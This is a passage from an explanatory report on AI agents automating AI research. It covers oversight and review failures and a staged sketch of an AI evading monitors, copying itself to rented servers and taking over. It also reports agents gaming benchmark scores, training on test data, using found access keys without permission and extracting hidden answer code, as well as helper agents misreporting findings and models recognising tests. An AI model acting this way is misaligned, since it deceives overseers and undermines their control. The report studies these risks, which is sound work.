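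Reading a random sample is a good way to find common faults but a very poor way to find a rare one, and a rare one might be enough to cause a disaster. The 1,000 readers could fully read about 170 researcher-days of output each day. If one researcher-day in a thousand contained a particular fault, they would find it about once a week, provided they recognised it. But if an agent sabotaged a single training run, and the evidence was in one researcher-day out of 2 million, they would have less than a 0.01% chance of reading it.

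Chan, Padarath and colleagues offer a more hopeful comparison with high-level programming languages. These languages let programmers write much more complex software than they could in the processor's own instructions, and the software still does roughly what they intended. Programmers rely on a compiler to translate their code. But a compiler follows fixed rules that people can test, whereas a research agent makes judgement calls about what to try and what the results mean.

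A company could have other AI systems read everything the agents produce and pass on what matters. Such a reviewer would have to understand the work about as well as the agents doing it, report on it honestly and make different mistakes from theirs. The last requirement is difficult to meet if the company uses similar models for both jobs. In the case studies in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, agents that repeated a research project independently tended to arrive at the same strategies and fail in the same ways, so a second opinion from the same model is less useful than one from a second person.

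Shared mistakes also make it hard to judge how strong a large body of evidence is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten papers by AI agents that each offer evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. If the papers all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is 10%. Most proposed methods for using AI to check difficult work break a hard question into easier ones, but Bowkis and colleagues think none of them properly accounts for shared errors when combining the answers.

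Lermen adds that a company can't assume it will have a reliable, aligned reviewer when it starts automating alignment research, because producing one is among the goals of that research. Catching misbehaviour may also be getting harder. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to catch AI systems misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

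### Losing the habit and skill of checking

Even if the summaries were good, people might stop questioning them, or lose the knowledge they need to judge them. Human review would then weaken just as companies handed more of the work to agents.

Lermen bases the claim about carelessness on research into automation in other fields, where people double-check less after the first few rounds of output turn out to be fine. This carelessness could be worse in AI research, because the work is hard to spot-check. Automatic alarms might not solve the problem. People learn to ignore alarms after false ones, and even when an alarm is correct, they still have to work out how to fix whatever set it off.

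The claim about skill comes mainly from reasoning about how the job would change. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that researchers who spend their time instructing agents could lose the detailed knowledge of code and systems needed to find errors. There might also be far fewer researchers, and they might have to make decisions faster. In the extreme case, a handful of people would make the most important decisions about dangerous AI, with few colleagues in a position to object.

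But agents could also free researchers to spend more time on oversight, although a company might prefer them to spend it on making its models more capable. Better agents may also make fewer mistakes, in which case it would be reasonable to check each piece of work less. Suppose that agents make a mistake in 5% of their work and reviewers catch 90% of those mistakes, leaving unnoticed mistakes in 0.5% of the work. If the agents improve until only 0.5% of their work contains a mistake, but the reviewers become complacent and catch only 20%, then 0.4% of the work still contains an unnoticed mistake, and nearly all of the improvement is lost. If the agents also produce ten times as much work, there are eight times as many unnoticed mistakes as before.

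Nobody has published figures on how often mistakes made by AI get past human review at an AI company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues say there is little data on this, and propose that companies look back at past work to find out. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Companies could also use such exercises to keep reviewers alert. This makes loss of human skill one of the more preventable routes to losing control, as long as companies are willing to pay people to do some work that agents could do faster.

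### Passing misalignment to the next generation

Bad review matters more if the agents are building systems that will replace them. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) charts the ways in which an AI system could bring about a loss of control while doing AI research, without any person helping it. Apollo, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, sets three conditions for the map to apply:

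1. A company uses the system for AI research and development.
2. The system is highly capable.
3. It is misaligned and has a tendency to scheme.

The leading companies already meet the first condition. They are also making their systems more capable, and Apollo does not assume that a system could carry out every step perfectly or unnoticed. The main uncertainty is therefore whether a company would use a scheming system. Apollo considers it plausible that a company could do so unknowingly, since a scheming system would try to hide its intentions. A lack of detected scheming is therefore not proof of safety, but this doesn't make scheming likely.

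To shape its successor's goals, a scheming agent would need to work on a part of training that affects them, know which changes would produce the goals it wanted, and make those changes without reviewers or later tests detecting them. Human developers do not know how to give a model exactly the goals they intend, and an agent might not know either.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) provides some evidence on how precisely one model can pass a trait to another. Zhao and Zhong told a "teacher" model that its favourite colour was emerald, for instance, and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers without showing it the instruction. Afterwards the student was often more likely to name the teacher's colour or a related one when asked for its favourite. But in 75% of 900 comparisons, covering several kinds of trait and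 training data, another answer gained more than the teacher's own. A teacher told to favour emerald could make the student favour green, for example.

Traits can therefore pass through data that looks harmless, but not very accurately. A scheming model that tried to pass on an exact goal this way might produce a successor with a somewhat different goal, which could still be dangerous. The experiment used small open models and trivial preferences, and other researchers have found the effect brittle. The teacher and student also started as copies of the same model. The situation would be similar if a company kept training an existing model, but might not be if it trained a new one from scratch.

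Misalignment could also get worse over generations without any scheming. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which "Agent N" does the research needed to align Agent N+1 and helps assess whether it is safe. If the assessment looks good enough, Agent N+1 goes to work on Agent N+2. A serious error in the assessment could put a misaligned system in charge of the next round, even though Agent N was trying to do its job.

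One argument is that agents' errors will probably be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones that judges miss. Agents can also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could recognize the test from the file name. Eventually, the research may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

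Scientists often discover their mistakes through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because the experiment that reveals a mistake could be the deployment of a dangerous AI. Their argument is most convincing for systems powerful enough to do irreversible damage. People can often survive and learn from the failures of weaker systems, although the lessons may not apply to stronger ones.

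In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) give a small-scale example of faults growing over repeated rounds of training. They trained each of two open models to imitate the answers it would have given after seeing an extra cue, such as the word "Excellent". Each updated model then became the teacher for the next round. At the start, both models gave safe answers to all the harmful requests used in training. In the version of the experiment with the largest effect, one model went from complying with 26% of harmful test questions to 94%, and the other from 31% to 97%. Neither model got worse at mathematics or following instructions, so a company that tested only for ability would have missed the change.

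The models became more willing to help with harmful requests, but this involved no scheming and is a long way from models developing goals of their own. The reported figures come from the point in training where the safety scores were worst. Training on harmless requests had this effect when the researchers had specially selected the requests, but not when the requests were chosen at random. An ordinary safety test between rounds would have revealed the problem. The experiment is good evidence that faults can compound when nobody checks for them. It is weak evidence that they would compound in a company that checks for them.

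Checks of this kind seem feasible, at least on a small scale. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a "Goal Drift Index" that tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of a model's output as the model improves itself. In tests on three kinds of task, output quality improved while the method's own measures of alignment stayed stable. It is still unclear how well the index would work against a model trying to fool it.

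Some alignment research may also be easier to check than Bowkis and colleagues fear. Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much of it resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Anthropic has chosen to automate work on problems such as deception and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) partly because public benchmarks exist for them, so measuring progress doesn't depend on a fallible person's opinion. But a benchmark helps only if it measures the right thing, and in the case studies of automated alignment runs, agents trying to raise a score often misunderstood what the task was meant to achieve.

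### Less time to study each generation

People find some faults in a model by testing it and others only after using it for a while. If the next model arrives before they understand the current one, they may build the same faults into a more capable system. Lermen worries in particular about the period in which AI goes from human-level to strongly superhuman research ability. If this period is very short, people will have little time to study the systems and apply what they learn to the next generation.

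Progress is already fast without any such acceleration. Lermen calculates that "effective compute" doubles roughly every 3.7 months, combining the growth in computing hardware with better algorithms, which halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee the most advanced systems. It adds that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a careful test just before public release could come too late.

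Acceleration would also increase the progress a company gives up by being cautious. When OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer of 2026, it lost two weeks of progress on its latest models. If research were going ten times as fast, it would lose as much progress in a pause of the same length as it now makes in twenty weeks. A company with a close competitor would find that much harder to accept, even if it had found the same problem.

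But a fast laboratory could also speed up its safety tests, and automated research does not force a company to train each successor as soon as it can. The argument therefore depends on competition or overconfidence stopping companies from waiting. It also matters whether alignment research speeds up as much as other AI research. Carlsmith suggests that in an intelligence explosion, experience from automating other sciences could come too late to help, after much of the time needed for alignment research has passed.

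The size of each capability gain matters as well as the pace. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe works best if each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, so that the older agent can still do the research needed to align its successor. Smaller gains would make each check easier but require more checks. If each check had a 2% chance of wrongly approving a misaligned system, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such error in twenty generations would be about a third. Later checks might catch an earlier error, unless the misaligned system was helping to run them.

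### When people could no longer go back

Companies can currently respond to a bad model by retraining it, going back to an earlier one or pausing. Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman, misaligned system might make all three impossible.

People can undo a fault by going back to an earlier model only if that model doesn't have it. If the fault had built up over many generations, they might not know how far back to go, and a much older model might be unable to maintain the systems its successors had built. The newer system might also resist being replaced. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023) that improving an AI could change its goals, and that a successor with different goals would want to keep them.

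Retraining a model depends on knowing what is wrong with it. The model might behave well in training and differently afterwards, and if agents ran the training software, they could give people false results. A pause works only if people control all the hardware the system is running on, and they would not if it had copied itself elsewhere.

Lermen sketches one way in which these options could disappear:

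| Stage | What the AI system does | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling oversight | It evades or alters its monitors, so that its abilities appear weaker and its alignment better than they are | Shut down the company's data centre, if they realised they needed to |
| Acquiring resources | It obtains cryptocurrency, rents servers and copies itself to them | Shut down several large data centres |
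| Eliminating competition | It breaks into other AI companies' data centres and slows their research | Turn it off through coordinated action |
| Dominating | It uses robots to secure its power supply and maintain its hardware, and spreads a dangerous virus | Nothing realistic |

According to Lermen, AI systems have already done each of the things in the first two stages separately, in some cases only in controlled tests. Doing them in sequence without anyone noticing is much harder. The later stages require a system that can take over whole data centres, as well as robots that do not yet exist. The sketch is therefore a weak basis for estimating how likely this outcome is. It is more useful for showing that people would have to act early, because stopping the system would be easiest in the first stage, when the false data would give them the least reason to try.

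Even a temporary loss of control could be extremely harmful. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that definitions differ on whether a loss of control must be permanent. The International AI Safety Report describes it as having no clear path back, while the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not necessarily imply that it is irreversible. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and costly to contain, but containment is still possible. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

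Most of Lermen's reasoning about lost options concerns strict loss of control. A bounded loss of control requires much less, and might not even require misalignment. Stix and colleagues think an ordinary malfunction could also trigger a loss of control if an AI system had enough access and resources. Solving alignment would therefore reduce the danger without removing it.

A company could also lose control gradually, without any hostile act. It might let agents approve small changes to its code, then larger ones, and then whole training runs. It might stop hiring people who could do the work themselves, and come to depend on systems that only the agents understood. Each decision could be sensible given how well the last one had turned out. The company could still shut the agents down, but doing so would halt its research and perhaps its products, so managers would have a strong reason to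 delay.

A sudden loss of control would most likely involve a system that deliberately hid something. A gradual loss could result from the volume of work, complacency and lost skills, with misalignment making it worse later. People would have more time to notice a gradual loss and could reverse it more easily in the early years, but there might never be an obvious moment to intervene. Its first steps are easier to believe than its outcome, since companies are already delegating more and more of their research to AI. Stix and colleagues leave the gradual disempowerment of humanity out of their classification because it is so uncertain.

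### Whether more capable systems would be safer

All of this would matter much less if AI systems became better aligned as they became more capable, and there are some signs that they do. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports improvement on several measures, including how well models follow developers' written rules. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He thinks this even though some researchers had feared that more reinforcement learning would produce deceptive agents with goals of their own, and several early models trained this way did cheat on tests or lie.

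Even if current models are mostly aligned, stronger ones may not be. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" despite its title. Windows on Theory concludes that alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater ability. A model that makes half as many serious mistakes per task is not safer overall if people give it ten times as many tasks, or if each mistake does far more damage.

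Some of the measured improvement may also not be real, because models can often tell when they are being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being tested in only about 1% of conversations, but its internal activity showed signs that it had recognised the test in about 29%. When researchers suppressed those signs, the model's behaviour became modestly worse. The effect is too small to account for all the progress, but it is a reason to trust good test results somewhat less as models improve.

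*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against an even more hopeful idea, that a sufficiently intelligent system would notice and fix its own flaws. It argues that turning an AI with alien goals into one that cares about people might be as hard as building an aligned AI from scratch, and that a system able to do it could probably also see that people were tricking it into doing so. This argument is strongest for systems with thoroughly alien goals. A system that mostly shared its developers' aims might want help removing its remaining faults.

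Salib argues that even a badly misaligned AI might refuse to build one more capable than itself. Like people who build AI more capable than themselves, it would risk creating a powerful competitor instead of a helper. Unless it knows how to align its successor with its own goals, it has a good reason not to build it. Salib concludes that AI self-improvement is substantially less likely than most people assume.

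This would be an odd kind of safety, since it relies on the AI caring about its own goals and being afraid to lose them. Salib also makes it conditional on AI systems understanding the danger before they can improve themselves, and today's agents already help build their successors, whether or not they understand the danger. The protection would also disappear if a misaligned system worked out how to pass on its goals reliably, because it could then build a stronger version of itself without worrying about competition.

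Even if a well-aligned model were wise enough to stop, as Anthropic thinks possible, the company could override it. The model's refusal would slow research, and managers might not be able to tell a wise refusal from a fault. They could retrain the model to continue or give the work to another model that did not object.

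## Controlled tests of AI systems doing research

How soon AI systems could build their own successors depends on how much research they can do without people. To measure this, researchers give agents a fixed task and compare their results with those of skilled people. Agents now beat people at some tasks that a program can score, but they do much worse on open questions that an expert has to judge.

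### How long a task agents can complete

AI models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and their progress is getting harder to measure, according to METR's November 20 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI system spends.

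*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI system's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks from those fields, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the human time for each task. It then runs the AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

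An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work by a new contractor than by an employee who already knows the code.

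| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently, it has doubled about every four months.

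The latest figures are very imprecise. Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had.

Cheating makes the figures harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected attempts to cheat more often than in any other public model tested with the same software, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might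 have been able to solve the task honestly.

METR can fix the shortage of long tasks by adding more, as it did in November, but very long tasks raise another problem. Unlike an hour of debugging, a project that takes weeks can often be usefully split between people. Cotra wonders whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down at that length. A group of agents might finish a month-long project by completing many short tasks, even if none of them could do a month of connected work.

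The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

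AI time horizons can double at a steady rate without ability improving steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to thirty minutes, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling of task length. This makes the growth in time horizons during 2024 look less impressive, but not the growth since.

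A more serious limitation is that nearly all these tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole, so its November update included tasks that require more judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress was still exponential on tasks with checkable answers.

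Time horizons are a poor guide to the length of project a company could hand to an agent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Tasks that a program can score

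Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

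This is strong evidence that Claude is better than people at this kind of work, but it doesn't mean Claude makes research 52 times faster. A speedup that large is possible only if the original code wastes most of its computing time. A company's engineers have usually tuned their main training code already, so it would have much less room for improvement. Anthropic also doesn't report how much people could speed up the code if they had several days.

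*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that covers post-training, the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into a useful assistant. The researchers gave agents a small "base" model that had not been post-trained, a benchmark on which to improve it, and ten hours on one high-end chip. The agents had internet access but no starter code or training data. They had to choose a method, find or create data, run the training and submit the finished model. The researchers tested them on every combination of four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, coding, the use of software tools, creative writing and health advice.

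The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of those models averaged 51.1%. The base models scored 18.1% without any training when their instructions included a few worked examples, so some of Opus 4.6's gain may have come from teaching a model the right format for its answers.

But agents sometimes beat the official versions. One raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a benchmark for using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's version. Google had trained its model to be good at many things, while the agent could concentrate on one. Even so, the agent had only ten hours of chip time, while official post-training takes thousands.

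Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes a PostTrainBench comparison from November for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing about 79% of the gap to the official version, which scored 44.8%. Opus 4.6 closed about 36% of the gap in the earlier test, but that figure is an average over four models, so the two are not exactly comparable.

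GPT-5.6 Sol's results were still uneven. Its version of Qwen3-4B beat the official one at using tools, by 93.5% to 84%, but scored 13.6% on creative writing, against the official version's 49.2%. The tool-use test has exact right answers, while another AI model judges the writing. This gap fits the difference METR found between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgement, but results from one model on two benchmarks can't establish the cause.

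Some agents broke the rules of PostTrainBench by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training their own, or using access keys they had come across to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used an AI judge to detect forbidden training data and swapped models, and assigned the base model's score to any run the judge flagged. Violations that the judge missed could still distort the scores.

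### Nine agents and two researchers

People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using feedback that is sometimes wrong. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents study a small version of this problem, in which a weak model labels the data for training a stronger one. The aim is for the strong model to perform as well as it would if all the labels were correct.

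The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered". A score of 0 means the strong student model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and training on correct labels would make the student right 80% of the time. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has recovered 0.97.

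Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task that involved predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours, and recovered 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour each.

Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, but the agents shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. Nobody told them what steps to follow, and in earlier trials a fixed workflow had made them less effective. The agents came up with their own hypotheses and designed every experiment. One of their methods, which trained the strong model only on the half of the examples whose labels best matched patterns the model had already learned, recovered 0.75 of the gap. The researchers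 had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

The comparison with people is not quite fair. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones. The result shows that a company can buy a lot of useful work on such a problem for $18,000, but not that an agent achieves more per hour than a researcher.

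The score of 0.97 probably also overstates how good the method is. The agents could submit unlimited answers and see each score, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test data. Some changed their answer to a single question and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained with many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score highest. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

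Data the agents had not practised on gives a better test of their methods. The best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers then took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's full-scale training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they applied it badly, and they tried only one of the agents' methods this way. This single failure is weak evidence that the agents' ideas don't work on large models, but no test has yet shown that they do.

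Besides the problem and the score, the researchers also supplied research directions. The agents did best when each started from a different, vaguely worded direction. Without these, they soon converged on a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly. This is some evidence for Trammell's worry that copies of one model coordinate badly because they think alike, but it also suggests that giving them different starting points is an easy remedy.

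### Open research questions

Many research questions have no score that a program can compute, so evaluators can test agents by submitting papers the agents write for peer review. The automated system AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But peer review is an unreliable test. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

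Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, and had its authors grade the answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

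They tried this with two papers. One was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting changes in the tables of data a model works on that make its answers less reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running itself, and more money for experiments.

The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the one on tables 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). The conclusions did not follow from the evidence, the choice of data and experiments seemed arbitrary, and the writing was very hard to understand.

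The agent's engineering was much better. It reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to repair a fault in the software around the agent, but they didn't have to repair the experiments. Before the results came in, nine of eleven collaborators had expected it to get stuck on errors. Its first hypotheses were also good, and the researchers recognised some of their own early ideas in them.

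The agent first ran into trouble when those hypotheses did not work. In the project on tables, it considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It had tested them on artificial or hand-picked examples, which were too limited to settle the question. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. In the project on personas, it planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five hours. Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

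The agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of trying something new. Kirgis and colleagues think AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case companies could use AI reviewers to train better research agents. They can't be sure, because both papers were bad and the reviewers might have rejected any paper.

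The agent did not fake its results. Helper agents misreported findings five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the people who ran the evaluation are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. The evaluation also required the agent to submit a paper, so it couldn't report that it had failed instead. None of this is likely to have turned good papers into clear rejections, but it could change the outcome in a closer case.

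### Why the results differ

The agents that did well on the weak-to-strong problem ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while the rejected papers in the shadow evaluations came from the newer Claude Opus 4.8, so a stronger model can't explain the better results. The software around the model is also an unlikely explanation, because Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. GPT-5.6 Sol did find a more realistic dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and spent most of that time switching between hypotheses.

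The more important difference is probably that the weak-to-strong problem had a score. An agent could try something, see within hours whether the score had gone up, and build on whatever worked, so even a poor choice of idea set it back only a little. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide for itself whether an experiment was convincing and whether a failure meant that the idea was wrong or the test was too small.

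The standards also differed. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents had to beat a week's work by two people. In the shadow evaluations, they had to match a paper that took a team months, although only on one of its questions. An agent could fail the shadow evaluations and still be useful as a junior researcher.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also found that careful work is easier for agents than original work. Its agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers, which two AI models reviewed. Both models rated the papers fairly high for correctness and low for novelty and clarity. One judged all five good enough for a workshop, while the other was less sure, and neither clearly recommended any for a main conference. When agents choose the question, a weak paper could result from a bad idea or bad execution. *Into the Unknown* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by giving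 agents a direction from a scientist and testing only how well they pursue it.

Anthropic has tested judgement on a smaller scale. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude and found 129 points at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to each of these points and had them propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, released about five months later, the figure was 64%.

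These were moments when the researcher had made a mistake, so 64% does not mean Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative than either figure alone. Even so, choosing the next step in an investigation is much easier than deciding whether the investigation is worth doing.

Newer models might do better on open questions. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. They plan further tests with stronger models. But models still have clear weaknesses outside research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two newest and most capable, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

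### Whether AI makes people faster

Most research still involves people and agents working together, so an agent may speed up a project even if it can't finish it alone. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up experienced developers working on their own open-source software, randomly choosing for each task whether they could use it. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster.

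That result is weak evidence about current agents, since the best models then had time horizons of about an hour or less, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models did speed developers up. By then the method had become unreliable, because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the experiment would have underestimated the speedup.

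METR has since tried a design in which everyone uses AI. Its November pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026), randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast.

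This is a large gain from switching to a newer model, and it does not depend on people's impressions of their own productivity. But it comes from a single task with a clear score, the kind of task on which AI improves fastest. The pilot also doesn't measure how much AI speeds people up, because that would require some people to work without it.

### How far the tests support full automation

Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Trends on scored tasks make this plausible for projects where people can say in advance how to measure success, but they are much weaker evidence about projects where most of the work is deciding what to measure.

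Designing a measure of progress may be the main obstacle to full automation. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research will move from having ideas and testing them to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without gaming them. That is one of the tasks at which agents failed most clearly in METR's November update. A company could automate nearly all its experiments and still need people to decide what counts as progress.

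It is unclear how much of AI research requires this kind of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended questions like theirs might not matter much for the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks, agents could do most of the work with few original ideas. The shadow evaluations would then be good evidence against AI replacing research scientists, but weak evidence against a large acceleration in AI progress.

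The tests also leave out the most expensive decisions. In the weak-to-strong study, each training run took less than two hours, so an agent could make many mistakes and still succeed. A company's main training run ties up hardware for months, and the company decides whether to start it, or stop it if it looks wrong, based on evidence from much smaller experiments. None of these tests measures how well an agent would make that decision, and only a few companies could afford to run one that did.

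## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies have the best evidence on how much agents speed up research, because only they can see how their staff use agents and how good their unreleased models are. Most of the figures they publish measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent use, which can grow much faster than progress. In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of Anthropic's progress, based on the company's internal records. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

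### What the companies report

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports that AI generates half of Google's new code.

AI can write a high share of the code without making the work go faster. An engineer who stops typing code and spends the same hours writing instructions and checking results could have AI write nearly 100% of their code and produce no more than before. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research makes this point in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique of Anthropic's productivity claims. The critique treats AI doing 90% of the work as far less useful than making the staff ten times as fast.

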